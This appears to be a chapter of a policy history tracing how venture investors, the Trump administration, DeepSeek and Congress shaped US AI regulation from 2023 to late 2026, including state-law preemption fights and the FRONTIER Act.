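The founders set out a fuller programme in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), published on 5 July 2024. They use "Little Tech" to mean technology start-ups, as opposed to "Big Tech incumbents", and call bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. The argument repeats Andreessen's theory of bootleggers, with start-ups as the victims.

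They complain that the government was prosecuting cryptocurrency companies, preparing to treat AI companies the same way, pressing banks to drop start-ups, stopping large companies from buying start-ups, favouring established suppliers in defence, and proposing to tax unrealized capital gains (increases in the value of unsold assets). They also ask for more nuclear power, more skilled immigration and help for American technology companies abroad. They write very little about AI regulation and nothing about open-weight models.

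The complaint about acquisitions fits badly with the rest. Venture investors make money when a start-up lists its shares or is bought by a larger company, so the firm loses when regulators block a sale. But a large company that can buy every promising rival becomes harder to challenge, so what is good for start-up investors may also be good for Big Tech. Andreessen sat on Meta's board, and on 1 November 2024 the founders issued a joint statement on AI policy with the leaders of Microsoft. They asked governments to regulate the misuse of AI rather than its development, and to protect open-source models.

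*The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024) dismisses the programme altogether. An earlier essay on Tech Policy Press says the programme aims to keep venture capital gains nearly untaxed and investors' portfolios nearly unregulated. That seems fair for the demands about tax and acquisitions, but it is less fair for AI, because academics with nothing invested in start-ups had also criticized parts of Biden's approach.

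### The founders back Trump

On 16 July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz announced on their podcast that they were supporting Donald Trump for president. Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, reports that their main reasons were taxes, AI and cryptocurrency. Andreessen said the "final straw" was a proposed tax on unrealized gains for people worth more than $100 million. He argued that founders whose wealth consisted of shares in a private company would have to keep selling them to pay the tax. He overstated the problem, because the Treasury's proposal would have let people with mostly illiquid assets postpone much of the tax in return for a later charge.

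On AI, the founders objected that Biden's order would determine who could operate the largest supercomputers, creating "an OPEC of AI". The order's text on govinfo, the government's documents site, does not support this. It required owners of large computing clusters to report them but not to get permission to run them. Andreessen also said officials had told him they could classify whole areas of mathematics, as the government had once done with nuclear physics. If an official did say this, Andreessen had reason to be alarmed, but the order did not grant that power.

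Most of the firm's political money was not directly related to AI. *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump* (Chapman and Allison, 2024) reports that by mid-July the firm had given $44 million to Fairshake, a super PAC that judges candidates by their positions on cryptocurrency. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.) The firm had announced $25 million of this in May, according to Schwartz (2024). Karpf notes that Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California.

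The donations to Trump were much smaller. BNN Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley’s Andreessen, Horowitz Give Millions to Trump* (2024) reports that each founder gave $2.5 million to Right for America, a super PAC supporting him, and that Andreessen gave another $844,600 to his campaign and party, the legal maximum. Together they gave about $5.8 million, less than a seventh of what Fairshake had received. Trump had $285 million at the start of July, so he did not depend on their money. In October Horowitz said he would also make a "significant" donation to Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent, although he did not know what her technology policies would be.

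### Investors in government

After winning the election, Trump gave posts to several of the investors' colleagues and allies. On 5 December 2024 he chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had hosted a $12 million fundraiser for him in San Francisco, as his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Later that month he chose Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as a senior policy adviser on AI, and nominated Scott Kupor, the firm's first employee, to run the agency that manages the federal civil service. Michael Kratsios, who became the president's science adviser, had worked for the investor Peter Thiel and for Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. But he had also been chief technology officer in Trump's first administration, so Trump did not need investors to recommend him.

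Vice President JD Vance had been a venture capitalist, and Andreessen had invested in his fund. Andreessen held no office at first, though he said in December that he had spent about half his time since the election at Trump's home in Florida. Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* reports that Trump named him to a council of science and technology advisers in March 2026. By then he and Horowitz had each given $12.5 million to Leading the Future, an AI-focused super PAC, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

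These appointments probably mattered more than the donations, because they let Sacks and Krishnan help write policy, which donors can only ask for. Sacks also kept some of his technology investments under ethics waivers from the White House, so he had a financial interest in an industry whose rules he was helping to decide.

### The repeal of Biden's order

Before Andreessen Horowitz entered electoral politics, Trump had already promised to cancel Executive Order 14110. The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* reports a speech he gave in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on 2 December 2023, twelve days before Horowitz's announcement. He said he would cancel the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans "on day one". His stated concern was free speech, and he accused the homeland security secretary of using AI to censor political opinions. He did not mention start-ups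 or compute thresholds.

The Republican platform, published on 8 July 2024, repeated the promise (Leighton, 2024, *GOP 2024 Platform Talks Tech*). It appeared three days after *The Little Tech Agenda* and eight days before the founders' endorsement. The platform accused the order of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". Horowitz read this passage aloud on his podcast with Andreessen and called it a good plan. Fortune (2024) adds that the two men had discussed the proposals with Trump over dinner. The dinner is unlikely to have produced the promise, but it may have strengthened Trump's commitment or added the complaint about innovation to the older one about speech.

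Other conservatives had their own objections. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the White House should not have tried to make AI law "by executive decree". Someone could hold this view about presidential power without objecting to the thresholds.

Trump repealed Biden's AI order hours after his inauguration on 20 January 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revokes 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The AI order is the 59th on the list, between one that ended Covid vaccination requirements and one that imposed sanctions over violence in the West Bank. In the introduction, Trump attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI. He was cancelling so much of Biden's work that he would probably have included the AI order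 whatever investors thought of it.

The replacement, Executive Order 14179, followed on 23 January and was published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It set a national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias". Sacks, the science adviser and the national security adviser had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, identify whatever conflicted with the new policy, and produce an action plan within 180 days. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), attributes the repeal to this second order, but the repeal had happened three days earlier.

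The repeal ended the developers' reporting duty. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the duty permanent, with quarterly reports. The proposal kept the same threshold for models, so it would not have covered the smaller developers the investors worried about. The department never finished the rule.

Some of the agencies' work under Biden's order outlasted it. Defense One (2024) reported that the order led to guidance on the government's own use of AI in risky settings, such as benefits, and to a rule against discrimination in health programmes. Trump's budget office replaced the guidance in April 2025 but still required agencies to test and monitor high-impact systems. The administration therefore remained fairly cautious about the government's own AI but removed almost all of the duties on the companies that develop it.

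### DeepSeek and the two lessons about China

On the day of the repeal, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. On several tests of mathematics and programming, it came close to o1, OpenAI's best reasoning model on sale at the time. DeepSeek published the weights under a licence that let anyone use them commercially. A week later, the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day because investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips.

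DeepSeek had built R1 from an earlier model, V3, and said that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million. This figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, so many comparisons with American spending were misleading. But V3 was certainly economical. It has 671 billion parameters and uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the usual formula gives its training computation as

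6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold in Biden's order and a third of the European one. The extra training that produced R1 added comparatively little. A model close to the best in the world would therefore have fallen below both thresholds, which is a problem for regulation based on computation alone.

Opponents of regulation concluded that the United States could not risk slowing down. Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Sacks wrote that R1 proved Trump was right to cancel Biden's order. He said Biden had held back American companies without asking whether China would do the same to its own. This argument was weak because the order had required little from developers except reports, and OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months before R1.

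A better argument, based on marginal risk, was that forbidding an American company to publish the weights of a model no better than R1 would protect hardly anyone, and that programmers around the world would build on the Chinese model instead. This persuaded people who had little sympathy with accelerationism, though it does not justify publishing a model much more dangerous than anything China has published. R1 also changed minds at OpenAI, which sold closed models. On 31 January Altman said that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and in March he announced that it would publish the weights of a new model.

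The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and some commentators thought R1 showed that these controls had failed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who supported the controls, replied in an essay that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost consistent with the usual fall in prices. He argued that better methods make each chip more valuable, so it matters more who has the most chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

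The timing also weakens the claim that the controls had failed. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the first version of the controls and Washington banned a year later. R1 therefore shows what a good team could do with chips it had been allowed to buy. Both sides had money at stake here too, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell them chips.

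The administration at first tried to combine few rules for American developers with strict controls on chip exports, which are compatible policies. But in May 2025 it cancelled a Biden rule that would have limited chip sales to most countries, and in July it agreed to let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a weaker chip it had restricted in April. Sacks defended the sales as a way to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. The administration's allies mostly agreed that competition with China was a reason to deregulate, but they disagreed about what it meant for chip exports.

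### Paris and the renamed institutes

On 11 February 2025, Vance presented the new policy at a summit in Paris, part of the series that began at Bletchley Park. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) quotes him as saying, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." He also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. His best-known line was that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, The Spectator). The law firm Mintz, in *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), lists four priorities: American technological leadership, light regulation, the removal of ideological bias and benefits for workers.

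Vance also advised governments to be suspicious when a large incumbent asks for safety rules. This closely resembles Andreessen's argument, but Vance held the view before he took office. He told a Senate hearing in July 2024 that premature regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents". He did not reject safety entirely. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes his assurance that his approach did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". Richards (2025) welcomed the speech for the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents far more businesses than the venture investors do.

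The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Three days after the speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its staff and continued to study whether AI systems might escape human control. American venture capitalists had no obvious influence on the renaming. Ministers may have hoped to please Washington, but they also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain.

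On 3 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But CAISI continued to test whether models could help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group that regarded Biden's order as a censorship scheme, objected in *Initiative #7* (2025) that the administration had "simply rebranded" the institute instead of dismantling it.

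The institute's survival suited the largest developers. In October 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft had joined dozens of other organizations in asking Congress to establish it permanently in law. They had practical reasons to support a body that could use secret information about weapons to test models but could not punish anyone.

### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, the White House published the plan that Executive Order 14179 required. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and international policy, and includes a promise to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". The plan also directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money, soon after the Senate voted down a moratorium on state AI laws.

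The plan describes open-source and open-weight models as valuable to start-ups, organizations with sensitive data and academic researchers. It adds that American open models could become global standards. DeepSeek had made this argument much more persuasive. The plan leaves the decision to publish a model to its developer, but says the government should create a supportive environment by helping start-ups and academics obtain computing power and encouraging small businesses to adopt open models.

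Like NTIA's report a year earlier, the plan left the law on model weights unchanged. NTIA had left open the possibility of restricting them later. The plan instead assigned CAISI to test the most capable models for national security risks, but did not specify what the government would do if an open model failed. As supporters of safety regulation had asked, the plan also proposed research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and required federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers.

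On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truth and ideological neutrality. Brookings (2025) argues that the administration was letting AI companies write their own rules while imposing ideological expectations that threatened free speech. An order about purchasing is much weaker than a law, but this one concerns the content of models' output, which Biden's reporting duty did not.

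### Influence and coincidence

The table compares these changes with what Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had asked for in public.

| Change | The investors' earlier position | Other likely sources |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order | Criticized the order in November 2023, backed repeal in July 2024 | Trump's promise of 2 December 2023 |
| No federal duties based on computation | Requested in December 2023 | Republican dislike of regulation, other business groups |
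| Support for open weights | Requested in November 2023 and November 2024 | Meta, academics, NTIA, DeepSeek |
| Renaming of the US institute | No request in their main policy statements | Republican complaints about censorship |
| Renaming of the UK institute | No request | British economic and foreign policy |
| Rules on ideological bias in federal purchases | No request in *The Little Tech Agenda* | Trump's campaign, Elon Musk |
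| More skilled immigration | Requested in July 2024 | Did not happen |

The investors' influence cannot be judged from policies that the Republican Party also wanted. Immigration is a better test because they disagreed about it. Krishnan's appointment caused a public quarrel in December 2024 when opponents of immigration discovered that he favoured more green cards for skilled workers. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new visas for such workers, nearly the opposite of what the founders had requested. They evidently could not move the president far from a position his voters cared about.

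Their influence was probably greatest on details that few voters followed, such as the support for open weights. Sacks helped direct the plan and Krishnan worked on it, but its main drafter on the White House staff was Dean Ball, who came from a free-market research centre and had independently opposed SB 1047. A different Republican administration would almost certainly have repealed Biden's order too, but its plan might well have been less enthusiastic about open models.

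A later episode is stronger evidence of industry influence because the draft of an order can be compared with the signed version. In spring 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos was so good at finding security flaws that the White House reconsidered its attitude to testing and drafted an order asking developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. CIO Dive reports that technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought this was too long. The order Trump signed on 2 June asked for 30 days, and Defense One (2026) adds that it forbade agencies to require licences or advance approval. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the order Trump had repealed, though the review of new models is voluntary.

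## Attempts to override state AI laws, May 2025 to December 2026

Trump removed the main federal duties on AI developers when he repealed Biden's order in January 2025, but state laws stayed in force and were growing in number. Colorado had passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems, Wiener was preparing a successor to SB 1047, and legislators elsewhere were proposing rules on deepfakes, chatbots and hiring software. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

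Opponents of regulation could fight these bills one at a time, but this was slow and often failed. The veto of SB 1047 had depended on one governor's decision. When CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, he signed it. One act of Congress could preempt, or override, all such state laws at once. OpenAI had asked the White House for preemption in March 2025, and Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and Google also wanted a national standard.

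### The patchwork argument and the states' reply

Supporters of preemption argue that a company selling the same model everywhere cannot sensibly follow fifty different sets of rules. In January 2026 a coalition of free-market groups told Congress that the growing fragmentation of rules threatened national security (Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, 2026). Erin Houchin, a Republican congresswoman from Indiana, warned that the United States could fall behind China because of a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

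At a debate in Washington on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, made the argument more concrete by pointing to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they need to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He added that small businesses suffer most from such conflicts and may withdraw from some states.

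Contradictions like this one justify a federal rule, but most differences between state laws are not contradictions, and a company can usually deal with them by following the strictest law. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce measures the problem by the more than 1,100 bills that legislators introduced in 2025. That is a poor measure of the burden on companies, because only about one bill in nine passed. Crenshaw also cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute, a free-enterprise think tank, that Colorado would have 40,000 fewer jobs under its law, more than 1% of the state's total. Nobody can check this projection, because Colorado replaced the law before it took effect.

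State legislators replied that they were legislating because Congress was not. Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator in Maryland, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus made this case in an open letter that legislators from several other states also signed. *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees* (Hester and Marcus, 2025) calls preemption a major step backwards. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who debated Schruers in December, argued that states can try different approaches and show Congress which ones work. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but keep state authority over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety.

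The patchwork argument supports replacing state laws with one set of rules rather than only blocking them, but for the first year the campaign offered Congress no replacement.

### The $600 billion estimate

In November 2025 CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* attributes $39 billion of the total to cheaper government purchases and the other $561 billion to extra tax revenue. The revenue figure depends on the assumptions that state laws would slow the adoption of AI, that faster adoption would make the economy more productive, and that the government would collect its usual share of the growth.

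Federal taxes take about 17% of American GDP, so $561 billion in revenue implies roughly

$561 billion / 0.17 ≈ $3.3 trillion

of additional output over ten years, or $330 billion in an average year. That is about 1% of the present American economy. AI may well add that much to output, but Wagener has to attribute the whole amount to blocking state laws. Most of the 131 laws of 2025 would have to be far more obstructive than they look, or the states would have to pass much harsher ones.

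Wagener published another estimate that put the benefit at no more than $269 billion, with $65 billion from procurement and up to $204 billion from taxes. His estimate more than doubles when he changes his assumptions, so it is weak evidence for any particular figure. It also leaves out any discrimination, fraud or accidents the state laws would have prevented, some of which would also cost the government money.

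### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a clause to the budget bill that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. Section 43201(c) would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The House passed the bill on 22 May by one vote. Alliance for the Future (2025), a small Washington group whose founders included supporters of e/acc, urged the Senate to keep the clause. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that the clause was far too blunt.

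Republicans used the budget bill because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. Every provision in such a bill has to affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort in the Senate, made the moratorium a condition for receiving new money from BEAD, a federal programme for building broadband networks. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the moratorium's supporters renamed it a "temporary pause", exempted generally applicable laws and cut it from ten years to five.

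The clause also raised a constitutional problem, which Hung (2026) analyses. Under the anti-commandeering doctrine, Congress can regulate companies and override state laws that conflict with its rules, but it can't simply order states not to legislate. The moratorium contained no rules for AI companies, so a state could have argued that it was such an order. Its defenders could have answered that it gave companies a federal right to operate without state rules. No court had to decide, because on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

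Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the vote suggests, although Hung calls the result a clear rejection. A compromise between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had collapsed the day before, and once the clause was certain to fail, its supporters had no reason to vote for it. Cruz himself voted to remove it. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, attributes the failure to vague drafting and to the awkward workarounds that the budget rules required. Those problems mattered, but the moratorium could probably have survived them if Republicans had been united.

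### Why Republican officials and child-safety groups broke away

eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among the opponents of the moratorium. Forty attorneys general from both parties had written against it in May, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, followed in June. Few of them were worried about human extinction. Many had signed or were enforcing laws that the moratorium would have suspended, and Republicans have traditionally defended the states against Washington. Tennessee, for example, had a 2024 law protecting musicians against AI imitations of their voices. Many conservatives also distrusted large technology companies after years of argument over social media censorship, so a ban on regulating those companies was hard to present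 as a conservative cause.

Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media had watched Congress debate online protections for years without passing the ones they wanted. From that experience, they concluded that giving up state laws for a promised federal one would leave them with neither. Blackburn gave a similar reason for abandoning her compromise with Cruz. The compromise would have exempted child-safety laws only if they did not unduly burden AI, and companies could have litigated that condition for years. AI was already being blamed for harm to children. In October 2024, a Florida mother had sued Character.AI, a chatbot company backed by Andreessen Horowitz, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

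The campaign had therefore created many of its own opponents. The moratorium threatened almost everyone who relied on a state AI law, including people with no interest in the safety movement, whereas SB 1047 had threatened a few developers of very large models. This fits Meyer and Staggenborg's condition that opposition forms when a movement's goals threaten the interests of some population, although here the threatening movement was itself a countermovement.

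### The defence bill and Executive Order 14365

Supporters tried again in November 2025, this time by seeking to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. S&P Global (2025) reports that Trump, Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce backed the attempt. CCIA released its $600 billion estimate to support it. Thirty-six attorneys general and Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, objected. Republican leaders left preemption out of the final bill in early December.

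On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to BEAD money left over after they had paid for their networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also called for a legislative proposal and a statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

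An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot cancel a state law. Only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress has given it, can preempt one. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, pointed this out within days. By the end of November 2026, no court had accepted the administration's theory of preemption. But a state that wants broadband money, or cannot easily afford a lawsuit, may change its law without waiting for a ruling.

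### Utah's HB 286

The administration also used its influence within the party. Fiefia, who had worked in sales at Google, introduced HB 286, the AI Transparency Act, in Utah's 2026 session. The bill covered developers who trained models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties applied to those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Those whose chatbot had a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors would also have needed a child-protection plan. Whistleblowers could have sued employers who punished them.

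On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The letter had no legal force. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a House committee had approved the bill without dissent but that it died in the Senate, while Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it. In either case the letter was probably decisive, because the bill had met little resistance beforehand and Republicans controlled the legislature.

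The White House had said that federal preemption should not affect child-safety laws, but it opposed Fiefia's bill, which included a child-protection plan, without suggesting changes. This made its assurance less credible to the groups it needed to win over. Defying the White House does not seem to have hurt Fiefia. In June he beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

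### The March framework, Colorado and the FTC

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the legislative proposal that the order had requested. It asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace state AI laws. CCIA welcomed it, and EPIC criticized it the same day for promoting dangerous systems while offering little protection. The proposal would have no legal effect unless Congress acted.

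Colorado's 2024 Act required companies that made or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI and the Justice Department sued to stop it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed many of the testing requirements.

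The administration was only partly responsible for this change. Polis had signed the original law reluctantly and asked legislators to revise it, and they had already postponed it once. Local businesses also disliked it. The lawsuits probably sped up the rewriting and weakened the people who wanted to keep the stricter version. The law concerned discrimination rather than catastrophic risk, so its repeal did little to loosen safety rules for the largest models.

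On 1 July the FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The commission considers a law like Colorado's impliedly preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado had replaced the law used as the example seven weeks before the vote. Courts recognize implied preemption when a company cannot obey both the state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress intended. But Congress had never adopted a scheme for regulating AI, and the general ban on deception does not obviously conflict with a duty to prevent discrimination. Courts also need not agree with a policy statement, which only announces how an agency interprets the law. EPIC told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

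### The June 2026 draft

By early June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had led the White House to reconsider its attitude to testing. This made it plausible that a federal safety law could be traded for preemption of state AI laws.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed such a trade in a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have required developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. In return, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. States could still have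 regulated how people use AI.

Trahan's office said the preemption would cover a California law requiring summaries of training data and part of another on labelling AI-generated content. It described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". The distinction made little practical difference, and the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could preempt all three. State attorneys general would have helped enforce the federal rules, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) compared with the Clean Air Act.

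Two software trade groups, BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, among the draft's critics. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including Obernolte's former Democratic partner Ted Lieu, rejected it as a basis for discussion. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the clause in court to challenge state laws it was not meant to cover.

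They had reason to worry, because many choices a developer makes before release affect people afterwards. For example, a state rule on how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager could count as regulating either use or development. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but thought its preemption would make it harmful overall.

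### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors split the draft into separate bills and rewrote the safety part. They introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, with two more members from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning by the developer. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving otherwise unavailable help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaping human control.

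The duties increase with the size of the company over the previous three years:

- Any developer of a covered model must publish a report on its abilities, restrictions and risks before or when releasing it, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending must also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and report catastrophic risks from models it uses only internally.
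- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, the company must also retain an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department that continuously assesses whether its safeguards are adequate.

The heavier duties apply only to laboratories that meet both the revenue and the spending tests, so one that spent $5 billion on training but sold nothing would face only the lightest duties. The bill also lets the department raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. This fits badly with the bill's instruction to take better training methods into account, since better methods make smaller training runs more dangerous.

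The verification organization judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, a model worth $100 billion to society could pass with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $10 billion. SB 1047's test of unreasonable risk was vaguer but probably stricter. The organization loses its licence if models it approved lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem. However, people harmed by such a model could sue the organization only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

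The bill lets the secretary of commerce restrict or suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires new findings. The maximum fine is $10 million a day, and only people who wilfully violate an order face prison, for up to ten years. The bill has a Republican sponsor, and its criminal penalties are much heavier than those in SB 1047, whose opponents had wrongly claimed two years earlier that it could send honest developers to prison. The bill also protects developers by making this procedure the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe.

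Publishing a model's weights remains legal, but publishing them later may count as a substantial modification that requires a new risk report. An emergency order would also apply to fine-tuned copies, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. It couldn't retrieve weights that strangers had already downloaded.

### What Section 9(b) would displace

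Section 9(b) bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States keep their general laws and their powers over the use of AI, the protection of minors and their own purchases. This is much narrower than the June draft, and Public Knowledge now supports the bill, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

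It is unclear what "new" means in the clause. If it means obligations adopted after the Act, existing state laws would survive, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. The section also covers developers of any AI model, not just models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A state could not require the developer of a small but dangerous biological model to publish its safety tests, even though the federal bill would require nothing of that developer.

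The area of incident reporting is wider still, because it includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without always requiring a connection to catastrophe. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours regulation, fears that courts could apply the preemption to laws protecting patients and consumers. It also objects that the preemption would start immediately, while the market for verification would take years to develop. The safety frameworks would not be due for a year. The July bill is also harsher than the draft in that it has no expiry date. The three-year limit comes from the June version, though Keith's account of the December debate attributes it to the FRONTIER Act.

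On 19 November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed changing Section 9(b) to floor preemption, under which federal law displaces only weaker state laws. Her version would also require disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

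This comparison of the versions uses a hypothetical state law with the five provisions in the table, each of which is stricter than federal law or outside its scope.

| Provision of the state law | House moratorium, May 2025 | Draft of June 2026 | H.R. 9925, July 2026 | Trahan's proposal, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside safety audits every three months | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for three years | Blocked with no end date | Survives |
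| Published plans against catastrophic risks for models above 10^25 operations | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for three years | Blocked, with no federal duty for models below 10^26 | Probably survives |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable catastrophic risk | Blocked for ten years | Unclear, since release is where development ends | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Child-protection plans for chatbots | Blocked for ten years | Probably survives | Survives | Survives |
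| Duty on employers to tell applicants that AI screened them | Blocked for ten years | Survives | Survives | Survives |

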